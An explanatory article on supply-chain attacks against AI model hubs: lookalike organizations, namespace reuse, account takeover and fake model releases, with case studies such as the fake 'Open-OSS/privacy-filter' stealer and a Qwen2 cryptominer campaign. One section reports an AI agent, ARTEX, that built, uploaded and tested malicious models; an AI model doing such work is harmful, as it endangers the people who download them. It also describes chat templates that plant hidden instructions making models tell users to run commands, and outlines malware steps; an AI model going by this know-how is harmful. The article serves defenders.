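# Typosquatting, namespace reuse and hijacking of AI model repositories

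## What does a model's name on a hub identify?

Typosquatting, namespace reuse and repository hijacking are ways of making an AI model's name lead to an attacker's files. People and programs usually download models from a model hub, a public website that hosts them, and request each one by a short name such as google-bert/bert-base-cased. Whoever controls the files a name leads to can put a tampered model or ordinary malware on the machines that request it.

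Hugging Face runs the best-known hub. Other hubs include ModelScope, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, but on 4 December the purchase still awaited regulatory clearance and was planned to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

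### Repositories and namespaces

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration, documentation and sometimes code. Git, the system programmers use to track changes in source code, records each change to the folder as a commit, a snapshot of the whole folder. The repository keeps the sequence of commits as its history.

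A model's name consists of a namespace followed by a repository name, separated by a slash, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*. The namespace belongs to a user or an organization, and the publisher is the person or organization that controls it and uploads to it. Any organization member with write permission can upload, so a single namespace may represent a large and changing group of people.

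No two accounts can hold the same namespace at once. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, illustrates this with an invented developer, AIOrg, and its model AIOrg/Translator_v1. While AIOrg keeps its account, nobody else can register the name AIOrg. But any other account can have its own model named Translator_v1, containing whatever files the account holder chooses.

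### From a name to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to use AIOrg/Translator_v1 in a program. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, has a function called from_pretrained that takes the name and returns a working model. The developer writes one line, and the library and the hub then look up the name, choose a version, download it and load it.

The library first sends the name to the hub, which looks for the account and then for the repository inside it. If AIOrg has transferred the model to another account, the hub redirects the request to the new name, and the program keeps working without changes to its code. Publishers want this because it keeps existing links working. In *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, Wang worried that moving some models to an organization would break links already in circulation.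 The reply was that the old address redirects automatically after a rename. If the hub finds neither a repository nor a redirect, it returns a 404 error. Outsiders get the same error for a private repository, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, so they can't tell from the error alone whether the owner has closed the account, deleted the model or only hidden it.

Next comes the choice of a revision, meaning a particular version of the repository. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, a page of the Transformers documentation, lists three ways to specify one:

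- A branch is a line of development whose label moves forward with each new commit. The default branch has the name "main".
- A tag is a label that the publisher attaches to one commit, typically to mark a release.
- A commit hash is a long string that git computes from the contents of a commit and the history behind it.

A developer who doesn't specify a revision gets the newest commit on "main", so the same program can receive different files from one day to the next without any change to its code. A tag can also come to point to different files, because a publisher can delete it and create it again on another commit. A commit hash is more stable because any change to the files produces a new one. Pinning means requesting one exact commit hash instead of the newest version. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* notes that the library requires the full 40-character hash, not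 the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use.

The library then downloads the files into a folder on the user's machine. Even if the developer has given no revision, the folder is labelled with the hash of the commit that the hub supplied. The user can later check exactly which version arrived, which helps in an investigation but comes too late to prevent an attack.

Loading starts with the configuration file, which contains a field for the type of model. Transformers uses this field to select the matching program code, builds a model filled with random numbers, and replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. The library matches patterns in the model's name only if the field is missing. In that case, the spelling of the name, which the publisher chose, can determine how the software treats the model.

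### How loading can run code

A model is mostly numbers, but loading one can run code its publisher wrote. Many weights files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and opening such a file can run any command its author put in those instructions. Some repositories include their own model code, which Transformers runs on the user's machine if the developer enables the `trust_remote_code` setting. Others have documentation with instructions to run a script.

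Pickle files remain a security problem. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for the weights of PyTorch, a leading AI framework, and the hub displays warnings beside files that its scanners find unsafe. Trail of Bits nevertheless judged in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models from public sources have little or no protection against malicious files. The trust_remote_code setting is off by default, and Hugging Face advises developers to switch it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Hugging Face's *Loading models* also advises pinning the revision, because a publisher can change the code later.

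The request to run a command can also come from the model. Many models include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. Düzgün found templates on Hugging Face that added a hidden instruction to the conversation for the model to begin every answer with a command line, which a trusting user might copy and run. The template didn't have to break out of the restricted software that processes it, because the attack relied on the user to run the command.

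Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the numbers and a description of them, so opening a safetensors file cannot run code the way opening a pickle file can. from_pretrained prefers safetensors when a repository offers it, but the publisher decides which files to offer. A repository with safetensors weights can still include chat templates, model code and instructions to the reader, and a well-formed safetensors file may contain a model that somebody has retrained to give bad answers. The format also provides no evidence of who made or uploaded the file.

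### Holder, maker and contents

No step between looking up a model and loading it checks whether the account holder is the model's developer. The documented options of from_pretrained include the name, the revision and permission to run outside code, but not the expected publisher. Publishers can sign Git commits cryptographically, and Hugging Face recommends relying on signed commits, but users have to check the signatures separately.

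The name therefore identifies the account that holds the namespace at the moment of the request. That account often belongs to the model's developer, so people come to treat the name as a mark of origin. But the hub's ordinary functions routinely break that connection without any attacker. Publishers can rename repositories, move them from a personal account to an organization, or move them between organizations if they have the necessary rights in both. A company that buys another may well move dozens of models between organizations at once.

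Copying a model is even easier. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* describes a menu command that duplicates a public model into the user's own namespace almost instantly. By default, the copy keeps the second half of the original's name, so duplicating bigscience/bloom-560m gives the user a bloom-560m under their own account. The command doesn't work if the model requires access requests, its author has disabled duplication, or the copy would have to cross from one storage region to another. The hub compresses all earlier commits into one in the copy, so someone who inspects it can't trace the sequence of changes back to the developer or find the original's commit hashes.

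A name on a hub also doesn't have to match the files published under it. The account facebook-llama published files labeled "glm" and "thudm" in its repository *custom_code*. Llama is the model family of Meta, Facebook's parent company, while GLM is a Chinese family that began with THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University. The account's holder may have had an innocent reason for the mismatch. But the repository also includes Python code for configuring the model, so a user who relied on the account's name could end up deciding whether to run a stranger's code.

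### One-level names and owner/name pairs

Package registries, the public sites from which programmers install software libraries by name, faced these problems before model hubs did. Names on PyPI, the Python registry, have a single level. In the instructions in Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.25.1*, the reader installs a library under the single-level name huggingface_hub, then uses it to fetch a file from a model repository with a two-level name, zai-org/GLM-5.2.

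In a one-level namespace, only one project can be called huggingface_hub, so an impostor has to register a similar name and wait for someone to mistype or misread it. In a two-level namespace, an impostor can use the model's exact name and needs only a plausible owner name. People tend to refer to models by the second half alone. If a colleague recommends "GLM-5.2", the listener searches for it and must judge from the owner name which of several results came from the developer.

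The pair has a real advantage, which is that a user who has learned to recognize one owner can apply that knowledge to everything in the namespace. The same grouping raises the stakes when something goes wrong with the owner. A person who gains a lapsed namespace can recreate every model name that ever existed under it, whereas a lapsed project on a one-level registry exposes a single name. (The difference between the systems is not quite absolute. An example in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* downloads a model under the bare name gpt2, with no owner at all.)

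### Four ways in which the name can fail

Attacks on model names break the connection between the name and the intended publisher at different points, and a defence against one attack may do nothing against another. The example throughout is AIOrg/Translator_v1.

**Confusion with another name.** The user requests a name that resembles the right one, and the hub delivers exactly what was requested. Typosquatting is registering such a name. An attacker might register AI0rg, with a zero in place of the letter O, or AIOrg-models, which contains no spelling error. A lookalike organization imitates the developer's profile as well as its name. Pinning a hash does not help a user who copies it from the impostor's repository.

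**Reuse after the owner leaves.** Here the user has the correct name. AIOrg deletes its account, the hub makes the namespace available again, and a stranger registers it and uploads a new Translator_v1. Old programs, tutorials and catalogs still contain the name. These orphaned references now lead to the stranger's model, unless the program has pinned one of AIOrg's commits. Unit 42 calls this technique Model Namespace Reuse. On code hosts such as GitHub, where renaming an account can also free its old name, the usual term is repojacking.

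**Takeover of the genuine publisher.** An attacker may instead get into AIOrg's real account with a stolen password or access token (a secret string that a program uses to log in), or by taking control of the automated pipeline that uploads AIOrg's releases. The attacker's version would pass a check of the publisher's identity, because the name is correct and the account still has its history, followers and any badge from the hub. Users who have not pinned a version receive the attacker's version at their next download, and first-time users have no earlier version to compare it with.

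**Reliance on third-party copies.** Many users knowingly download a model from someone other than its developer. A re-uploader publishes a copy or conversion of another developer's model under their own namespace, often quantized so that it needs less memory and fits on smaller machines. The name may make this clear, with the re-uploader's account at the start and the new format at the end. Users may be wrong to assume that the conversion changed nothing else, because the re-uploader may have altered the model or started from a bad copy. Attackers can also imitate a re-uploader's account, break into it, or wait for it to lapse, so users of a copy of AIOrg's model depend on the security of the re-uploader's namespace as well as AIOrg's.

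## How do lookalike organizations pass for major developers?

Because a model's two-part name includes its owner, users judge the model largely by that owner, so an impostor needs a convincing owner name. Getting one on Hugging Face takes a few minutes. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* directs users to a web form for creating an organization, and the person who fills it in doesn't have to work for the company whose name they enter. In *Organization Verification*, a thread abdusahmbzuai started on Hugging Face's forum, a staff member confirmed that anyone can create an organization under any name that no other account has.

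The staff member was answering a participant called nan, who had found other people running an organization under the name and logo of nan's company and wanted to know how it had passed verification. The staff member took the account to be jina-ai, named after the AI company Jina AI, and replied that Hugging Face had never verified it. The company could register another name, such as jinaai, and have that verified. Hugging Face could also ask the holder to hand over the account, or the company could complain to the legal department. Jina AI now publishes its models as jinaai. The people behind jina-ai may have meant no harm, but for a time the obvious spelling of the company's name led to their account, and the real developer had to consider a variant.

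### What a visitor sees

An organization's page displays its name, logo, models and members. Each model has a model card, a page that documents it. The account holder supplies almost all of this and can copy much of it from the real developer. For example, a fake OpenAI repository from May 2026 copied the real model's description word for word, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Many genuine models are poorly documented, so poor documentation isn't a useful warning sign, and an impostor who copies a good model card can look more professional than a real developer. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) found no model card for spanbert-large-cased, then the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face with 6.9 million downloads a month. Of the 12 people they interviewed who reuse models from the hub, 11 had come across inadequate or inconsistent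 documentation.

The interviews also help explain why a famous owner name is worth imitating. Participants commonly chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they trusted those companies to have cleaned their training data. Jiang and colleagues noted that an impostor could also find a combination of model design and training data that nobody has published, then release something under that description while posing as a legitimate organization. A user searching for that combination would find no original to compare with the impostor's version.

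### Similar letters and plausible names

Some false names depend on the typeface. The pseudonymous security researcher 5stars217 complained in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* in March 2024 that several characters look alike on Hugging Face's site, including the numeral 1 and the lower-case L. An attacker could replace the capital I in AIOrg with a lower-case L to get AlOrg, which a computer treats as a different name even though the two look the same in many typefaces.

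This trick works on people who see the false name and click on it or copy it into a program. Someone who types the developer's name from memory will probably reach the real account. Attackers who register a misspelled name instead rely on people making typing errors.

Other false names are easy to read and sound right. Large companies often have more than one account, so users can't assume that the plainest name is the only genuine one. Meta publishes models as both facebook and meta-llama. IBM has an account called ibm but publishes its Granite models under ibm-granite. ByteDance uses both ByteDance and ByteDance-Seed. Someone familiar with these names could easily accept another one built the same way. The account facebook-llama combined parts of Meta's two genuine names, but its files carried the labels of a Chinese model family.

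A short history is weak evidence that an account is fake, because major companies sometimes start publishing late and then release a lot quickly. Baidu, the Chinese search company, went from no releases on the hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

### Invitations to a false organization

An attacker can also invite a company's real employees to join a fake organization. 5stars217 called this "organization confusion" and had found no more effective way to get malicious models in front of people. The attacker registers an organization in the company's name and enters employees' email addresses. Hugging Face then emails each of them an invitation, which looks more official than a message from a stranger's Gmail account because it really does come from Hugging Face.

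5stars217 found that some employees searched the hub for their employer, came across the fake organization and asked to join without being invited. Organizations can allow such requests through a setting. 5stars217 approved them and gave the new members permission to upload, and some created public or private repositories there.

The attacker can read and change everything employees upload to the false organization. Suppose an employee of AIOrg uploads a model there and tells a colleague where to find it. If the attacker adds malware to the file before the colleague downloads it, the colleague has little reason to suspect it, because they know who made the model and the organization has the company's name. The employees' profiles also make the member list more convincing to outsiders.

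5stars217 had used the method in red teaming, where security specialists attack an organization to test its defences, and in bug bounty programs, where companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. The post shows that the method works on some employees, but it gives no success rate.

5stars217 proposed several changes. Hugging Face could send invitations from the inviting user's address, so that recipients would see a stranger's address. It could look for one person running several accounts in the same browser session, because attackers often get careless about keeping their accounts separate. It could also require an organization's founder to have an email address at a matching web domain. This requirement would make it much harder for outsiders to take a company's name, but it would cause trouble for the many classes, volunteer groups and research projects without their own domains.

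A company can reduce the risk by creating its own organization first and telling employees its exact name. According to Hugging Face, if the company adds its web domain to the organization's settings, anyone with an email address at that domain can join. Employees then have less reason to respond to an unexpected invitation.

### Protect AI's findings in 2024

In 2024 the security company Protect AI found impostor organizations on Hugging Face using the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes the discovery, made through a scan of more than 500,000 models. Several of the impostors hosted models with malicious code.

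One false organization, alshaya, posed as the multinational retailer Alshaya Group. Its mobilenet repository contained a weights file named after a family of small image-recognition models. When somebody opened this pickle file, it sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. The operating system passes these settings to programs, and they often include the secret keys that programs use to log in to online services. Hugging Face's scan showed no warning for the file, but ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, flagged the unsafe instruction.

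The code in facebook-llama/custom_code ran only if the user had enabled trust_remote_code. Three Python files then contacted webhook.site, a public service that records the web requests it receives. Protect AI also found malicious code in other repositories under the account. This makes an innocent mix-up of names much less likely, but it doesn't establish the account holder's intent, because a request to webhook.site can carry stolen data or just tell a tester that the code has run.

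Testers were active on the hub. 5stars217 had seen some of their own code in articles about malicious models, and suspected that bounty hunters and red teams had uploaded many of the other models. That could explain some of the names Protect AI found. An organization called Hyatt would attract few people looking for AI models, but Hyatt's employees might well join it.

The alshaya file was dangerous to anyone who opened it, regardless of who wrote it. But if testers created many of these accounts, Protect AI's list is weaker evidence of how often criminals impersonate companies. Protect AI also sells a product that checks whether models come from verified organizations, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

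Criminals can pose as a major developer without imitating its account name. In autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a model from Alibaba. Seven accounts published them, including MENXIANGYU and htt0118, whose names don't resemble Alibaba's (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model, and its code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Hugging Face had counted 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though the number of infected machines may be quite different. Only the part of the name after the slash suggested Qwen, so a search for lookalike organizations would have missed the campaign.

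### How common are lookalikes?

In June 2025 Ningyuan Li of Beijing University of Technology and four colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large-scale study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They examined models, organizations and datasets (collections of examples for training or testing models).

| | Number examined | Compared with | Lookalikes found | Further judgement |
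|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 100 most downloaded models | 1,574 | 10.4% suspicious or harmful |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 100 most trending datasets | 625 | 42.2% of a sample apparently deliberate imitations |
| Organizations | 127,011 | Other organizations | 302 | 4.8% openly malicious |

The researchers counted roughly one model name in 650 as squatting. A similar name was only a reason to look more closely, and the last column gives their judgement after doing so. About 160 models seemed suspicious or harmful. Around 15 organizations, or about one in 9,000 of those examined, showed explicit malicious intent. The researchers reported all the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

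The percentages in the last column measure different things. Somebody can deliberately imitate a dataset's name, perhaps to attract attention, without putting anything harmful in it, so the high figure for datasets doesn't mean that they are four times as dangerous as models. That figure also comes from a sample, whereas the 625 is the full count of lookalike datasets.

Most lookalikes have ordinary explanations. Duplicates keep the original's name by default, and people who adapt a model often keep part of its name to show where it came from. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models, according to Hugging Face. Genuine names can also differ by only one letter, as with bloom-560m and bloomz-560m, both published by the research project BigScience. Automatic name comparison cannot show that both are legitimate.

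The test of open malice probably misses some organizations run by attackers. An attacker who has registered a company's name and is waiting for employees to join may not have uploaded anything, so the account would look much like one that a fan or a forgetful employee had created and abandoned. Outside researchers also couldn't see private repositories. Comparing models with the 100 most downloaded could miss imitations of less popular ones, including specialized models that matter a lot to a particular company. The study counted names and suspicious content, so its figures don't measure how many people the lookalikes deceived.

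### What the verified badge proves

Hugging Face gives some organizations a "Verified" badge. To apply, an organization enters its web domain in its account settings. In a thread started by the user abdusahmbzuai, a staff member explained that an organization receives the badge if its members have email addresses at that domain. According to an earlier reply, Hugging Face verifies organizations manually. The process can be slow. abdusahmbzuai saw a "pending verification" notice but received no email, and another participant later asked how long the check took because their company was still waiting.

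The badge is good evidence that people with access to a certain domain's email belong to the organization. An outsider who registers AIOrg's name on the hub shouldn't be able to get the badge with AIOrg's real domain. But an impostor could buy a similar domain and apply with email addresses there. The addresses would match the domain, so the application might succeed unless a reviewer noticed that the domain wasn't AIOrg's.

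Verification also covers the organization as a whole, but not the safety of its files. Jiang and colleagues found that any member with write permission could change every model the organization owned, so one careless or dishonest employee could upload a harmful file under the verified badge. Signed commits could connect each change to a person, but Jiang and colleagues found them in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022, or 0.21%. Only two verified organizations had a repository with signed commits.

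A missing badge is harder to interpret because few organizations have one. Jiang and colleagues found badges on 199 of 6,243 organizations, or 3.19%, so a user who avoided every unverified organization would have avoided nearly all the legitimate ones too. The hub is much larger now, and Li and colleagues studied a sample about 20 times as large.

Verification is more common among large companies. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 3.19% because it covers a small and wealthy group. Up to 350 of these companies had no verified account. Some may have no account, and others may never have submitted theirs for verification. A user who finds an unverified organization in such a company's name can't tell from the missing badge whether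 it is genuine.

Hugging Face also labels some organizations "Team" or "Enterprise", which are the names of its paid plans. A visitor might mistake these labels for proof of identity.

### Can a program see the badge?

The badge is visible only on the hub's website, and Protect AI warned that visitors can easily overlook its absence. In 2024, a program downloading a model had no way to require that the model come from a verified organization.

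Hugging Face has since added a function called get_organization_overview to version 0.36.0 of its Python library, which lets a program request information about an organization. According to Hugging Face's April 2026 documentation, a model's record includes its author, download count, likes and security scan status, but has no field showing whether the author is verified. A program that downloads a model in the usual way therefore gets no information about the badge, and a developer who wanted to check the organization would have to write a separate step.

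A company can instead give its programs a list of approved owners. The programs compare names character by character, so one that accepts AIOrg will reject AlOrg even if the two look identical on a screen. But somebody has to put the correct name on the list. That person can look for the badge and follow a link to the hub from the developer's own website, which an impostor on the hub doesn't control.

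## How do attackers exploit demand for newly released models?

When a developer releases a new model, many people search for it before they know what its files look like or which account publishes them. An impostor who uploads a fake version in the first days after release can reach users who are in a hurry and have little to compare it with.

A new model's genuine files can be hard to use at first, as they were with Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026. It has an unusual design in which half of the layers run three times. According to Rogge (2026) in *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, two leading programs for running language models supported it only in their nightly builds, unfinished versions published for testing, a week after its release. The published instructions covered two of Nvidia's data-centre chips but not the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card.

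Owners of that card had good reason to look for someone else's instructions or a converted copy, and a page that told them to install extra software wouldn't have seemed strange. By 27 November, a malicious "uncensored" copy of Inkling 2 Mini had 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It was one of five malicious models that Düzgün found, which together had 2,428 downloads.

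Attackers can use a model's name before its developer does. The security company JFrog found a repository called dtonala/DeepSeek-R2 while people were waiting for the Chinese company DeepSeek to follow up its popular R1 model. Peles (2024) explained in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* that the file installed a cryptocurrency miner. (The post is dated July 2024, which must be wrong because it mentions R1, released in January 2025.) The fake model did not use the safetensors format, which was a useful clue only to people who already knew that DeepSeek's official models do.

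### The false Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a different repository that was then among the most prominent on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the malware worked.

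The impostor used the model's exact name and changed only the owner, to "Open-OSS", which contains no spelling error. OSS is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and OpenAI had already used it in the name of its gpt-oss models, so the account could pass for an OpenAI branch that handled open releases.

The copied model card linked to OpenAI's genuine PDF about the model. The card differed from OpenAI's only in the setup instructions, which told users to copy the repository to their machine and run a batch file from it on Windows or a Python script on Mac or Linux. Copying the repository did not start the malware, so the attack depended on users running one of these files.

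The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers, partly because most of the accounts that liked the repository had names following the same automatic patterns. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the file. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

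### From a setup script to stolen passwords

The Python script first created a dummy model and printed fake training results so that it looked like an ordinary loader. A function named as if it checked the files' integrity then fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing short pieces of text.

Because the command was stored on JSON Keeper, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. A scanner that examined the repository would not have found the final malware there. Pinning the repository to a specific commit would not have helped much either, since that commit would still have run whatever command was on JSON Keeper at the time.

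The script used PowerShell, a tool built into Windows, to run the command in a hidden window. On Macs and Linux machines, this step failed without an error message. On Windows, the command downloaded a second script from a domain that resembled the address of a blockchain data service.

The second script triggered the usual Windows prompt for administrator rights, which was probably the victim's best chance to notice that something was wrong. It then downloaded the final program and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it. To start the program with the highest privileges, the script created a scheduled task with a name like the Microsoft Edge updater's, and deleted the task seconds later.

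The final program was only about one megabyte. It collected saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets, and stored logins for file servers. It also took screenshots and sent everything to a server the attacker controlled. Before doing so, it checked for signs that it was running on a security researcher's test machine.

HiddenLayer found that the malware was not set up to restart after a reboot. Password theft may not require this, because a single run can copy every password. A stolen login cookie can also let the thief into an account without the password or the second login step. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims to wipe the computer rather than try to clean it, and to replace every password and key stored on it.

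### Six repositories with the same loader

Some of the accounts that liked the false OpenAI Privacy Filter also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under that account, all uploaded on 24 April 2026, about two weeks before it found the false Privacy Filter. They contained a nearly identical script, which fetched its command from the same JSON Keeper address. The attacker could change what all seven repositories did by editing one short text at that address.

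The names copied those of current models or sounded like versions of them:

- Bonsai-8B-gguf
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF
- Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF
- supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2

Five of the six names include GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. These users often download conversions made by strangers. The longest name suggests that someone trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from Anthropic's Claude and then converted the result. Users wouldn't expect either company to publish such a model, so they had little reason to be suspicious of an unfamiliar owner name.

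The attacker made the fake Privacy Filter look like the work of a famous developer, but with anthfu's six repositories they relied on people's habit of using unofficial versions. HiddenLayer gives no download counts for those six, so it is unclear which disguise worked better.

The attacker may also have been active on npm, the JavaScript registry. On 26 April the domain that supplied the Privacy Filter malware was distributing another program, which contacted a server known from an attack through an npm package called trevlo. That package installed ValleyRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers that researchers attribute only to a Chinese group called Silver Fox, according to The Hacker News. HiddenLayer described the campaigns only as possibly linked, which seems right because criminals can share or rent servers.

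### An old model as bait

The fake Qwen2 models that Pluto Security found in autumn 2026 exploited steady demand for a familiar model. Qwen2 was no longer new, and by December Alibaba's real account, Qwen, was publishing Qwen4. The attackers presented the fakes as test models and aimed them at people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. Someone who only wants to test a server may not care much about the quality of a model's answers, and so may think less about where the model came from. Graphics cards can also be used to mine some cryptocurrencies.

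Antipov reported that the malicious Python code ran before the model loaded if the server's operator had enabled trust_remote_code, so the attack didn't need a software flaw. The miner was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted if stopped, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker send commands to the server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks found no problem. The scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. Many legitimate repositories include Python code, so a scanner cannot reject every model that has some.

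This had happened on a smaller scale in March 2026, when a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model posed as a Qwen2 model. It had no weights, only a pickle file of about ten kilobytes that opened a reverse shell. The pickle format was already known to be dangerous. Even so, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after three days and 108 downloads, every scanner on the hub either showed "No issue" or had not finished.

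Pluto Security discovered the first wave of the autumn campaign because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the connected accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the server. Hugging Face blocked the most popular repository, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still available when Pluto Security published its findings.

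The malicious models had more than 32,000 downloads in all, most of them for MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. This suggests that few downloads led to a lasting infection, although the estimate excludes any other wallets and anything the attacker gained through the reverse shells. In one case, nine machines, probably from the same cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

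Pluto Security suspected that the attacker was a Chinese-speaking criminal, based on comments in simplified Chinese, servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the attacker's working hours, but could not identify them.

### The AI agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake model on Hugging Face, ran the malware on its own machine and posted its own secrets online. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog investigated the files and concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested them. The agent was ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to carry out attacks, in this case GPT-5.4 accessed through a reseller.

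The false model had the name llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which suggests a retrained version of a small Meta model. It contained the same malicious code in more than one place:

- The configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had switched on trust_remote_code.
- Two pickle files would run the code when somebody opened them. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked this by default.
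- The chat template tried to escape from the restricted software that processes it. Transformers prevents this, but some servers process templates without the same protection.

The malware gathered passwords and keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to unknown addresses could easily miss this, because a server that loads models contacts Hugging Face all the time. But such a server rarely needs to upload anything, so the company can allow downloads from Hugging Face and block uploads.

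Fourteen seconds after the agent uploaded the model, the code ran on the agent's own machine. The stolen data included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. The data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server and a set of relays that passed traffic through home internet connections.

The agent then published nine malformed repositories that tested another part of the loading process. About five hours after the first model, the same account, now under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. It contained no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code searched for folders and settings that seem to belong to one service for running models, so the person directing the agent, whom JFrog could not identify, may have been targeting a single company.

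Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim, so the case is weak evidence of harm. It matters more because it suggests that fake models take little effort to produce. Within hours of a failed first attempt, the agent had produced one that drew no warning, and an attacker with such a tool could prepare a fake for every important release.

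### The same trick on a package registry

A new model also creates demand for software that works with it. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, somebody uploaded two malicious packages called deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI. The first name contains an extra "e", while the second is a plausible name for the company's official package. Dark Reading's *AI Malware Dressed Up as DeepSeek Packages Lurk in PyPi* described the targets as developers rushing to use the new technology.

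The packages came from an account called bvk, which was created in June 2023 and had no other activity. They collected information about the user and the computer, along with environment variables and any secret keys in them. The theft began only when the user typed an installed package's name as a command, according to Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*. The company concluded from comments in the code that the author had written it with an AI assistant.

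Positive Technologies was monitoring new uploads and reported the packages to PyPI almost immediately. PyPI blocked installation of both at 16:21 UTC, when deepseeek had been available for 28 minutes and deepseekai for eight. Administrators deleted the packages about 20 minutes later.

The packages still had 222 downloads, but most of these probably didn't come from developers who wanted DeepSeek. Only 18 came through pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages. Another 18 came from bandersnatch, which copies the registry automatically, and the rest came from browsers and other tools. Researchers and automatic scanners also download new packages. The figures don't show whether anyone ran the command that started the theft.

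### Free, leaked and invented versions

Most people who want a new AI product don't visit a model hub. Attackers reach them through fake installers and websites, which often explain why the product isn't in its usual place. According to TechInformed, the security company McAfee found malware in 2025 in files called DeepSeek-R1.Leaked.Version.exe and DeepSeek-VL2.Developer.Edition.exe. A user who believes a version has leaked won't expect to find it on the developer's website.

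A real leak works even better as a lure because people looking for leaked code have no official copy to check it against. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, and attackers set up a GitHub repository where they claimed to offer it. At least 533 people or programs downloaded the latest version of the malware, according to *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*.

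Attackers also lure users with free access to paid models. A GitHub repository called Claude-Opus-5-Free-Desktop claimed to offer one of Anthropic's models but delivered a Windows program that stole passwords. Uzan (2026) analysed the malware in *RevStealer* for the security company Morphisec. No window appeared when the user opened the download, and the program deleted itself after the theft. At one point only one of 66 antivirus programs recognized the file as malicious, according to *Fake “Claude Opus 5” Download Is a Password Stealer in Disguise* (2026).

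Attackers have also invented a model and advertised it on a genuine site. ChatGPT lets users create and share customized chatbots, and in autumn 2026 attackers made one called "Plus 5.6". They used it to send people to a fake security check on another site and persuade them to run a harmful Windows command, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*. Visitors who checked the first page's web address would have seen that they were on OpenAI's site.

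On 30 November 2026, nine new GitHub accounts posted fake installers within two hours for products including Qwen, the image generator FLUX and DeepSeek-R1, which was almost two years old by then. None of the repositories contained the promised software. Their instructions sent people to other websites to run a command or open a password-protected archive, according to InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending*.

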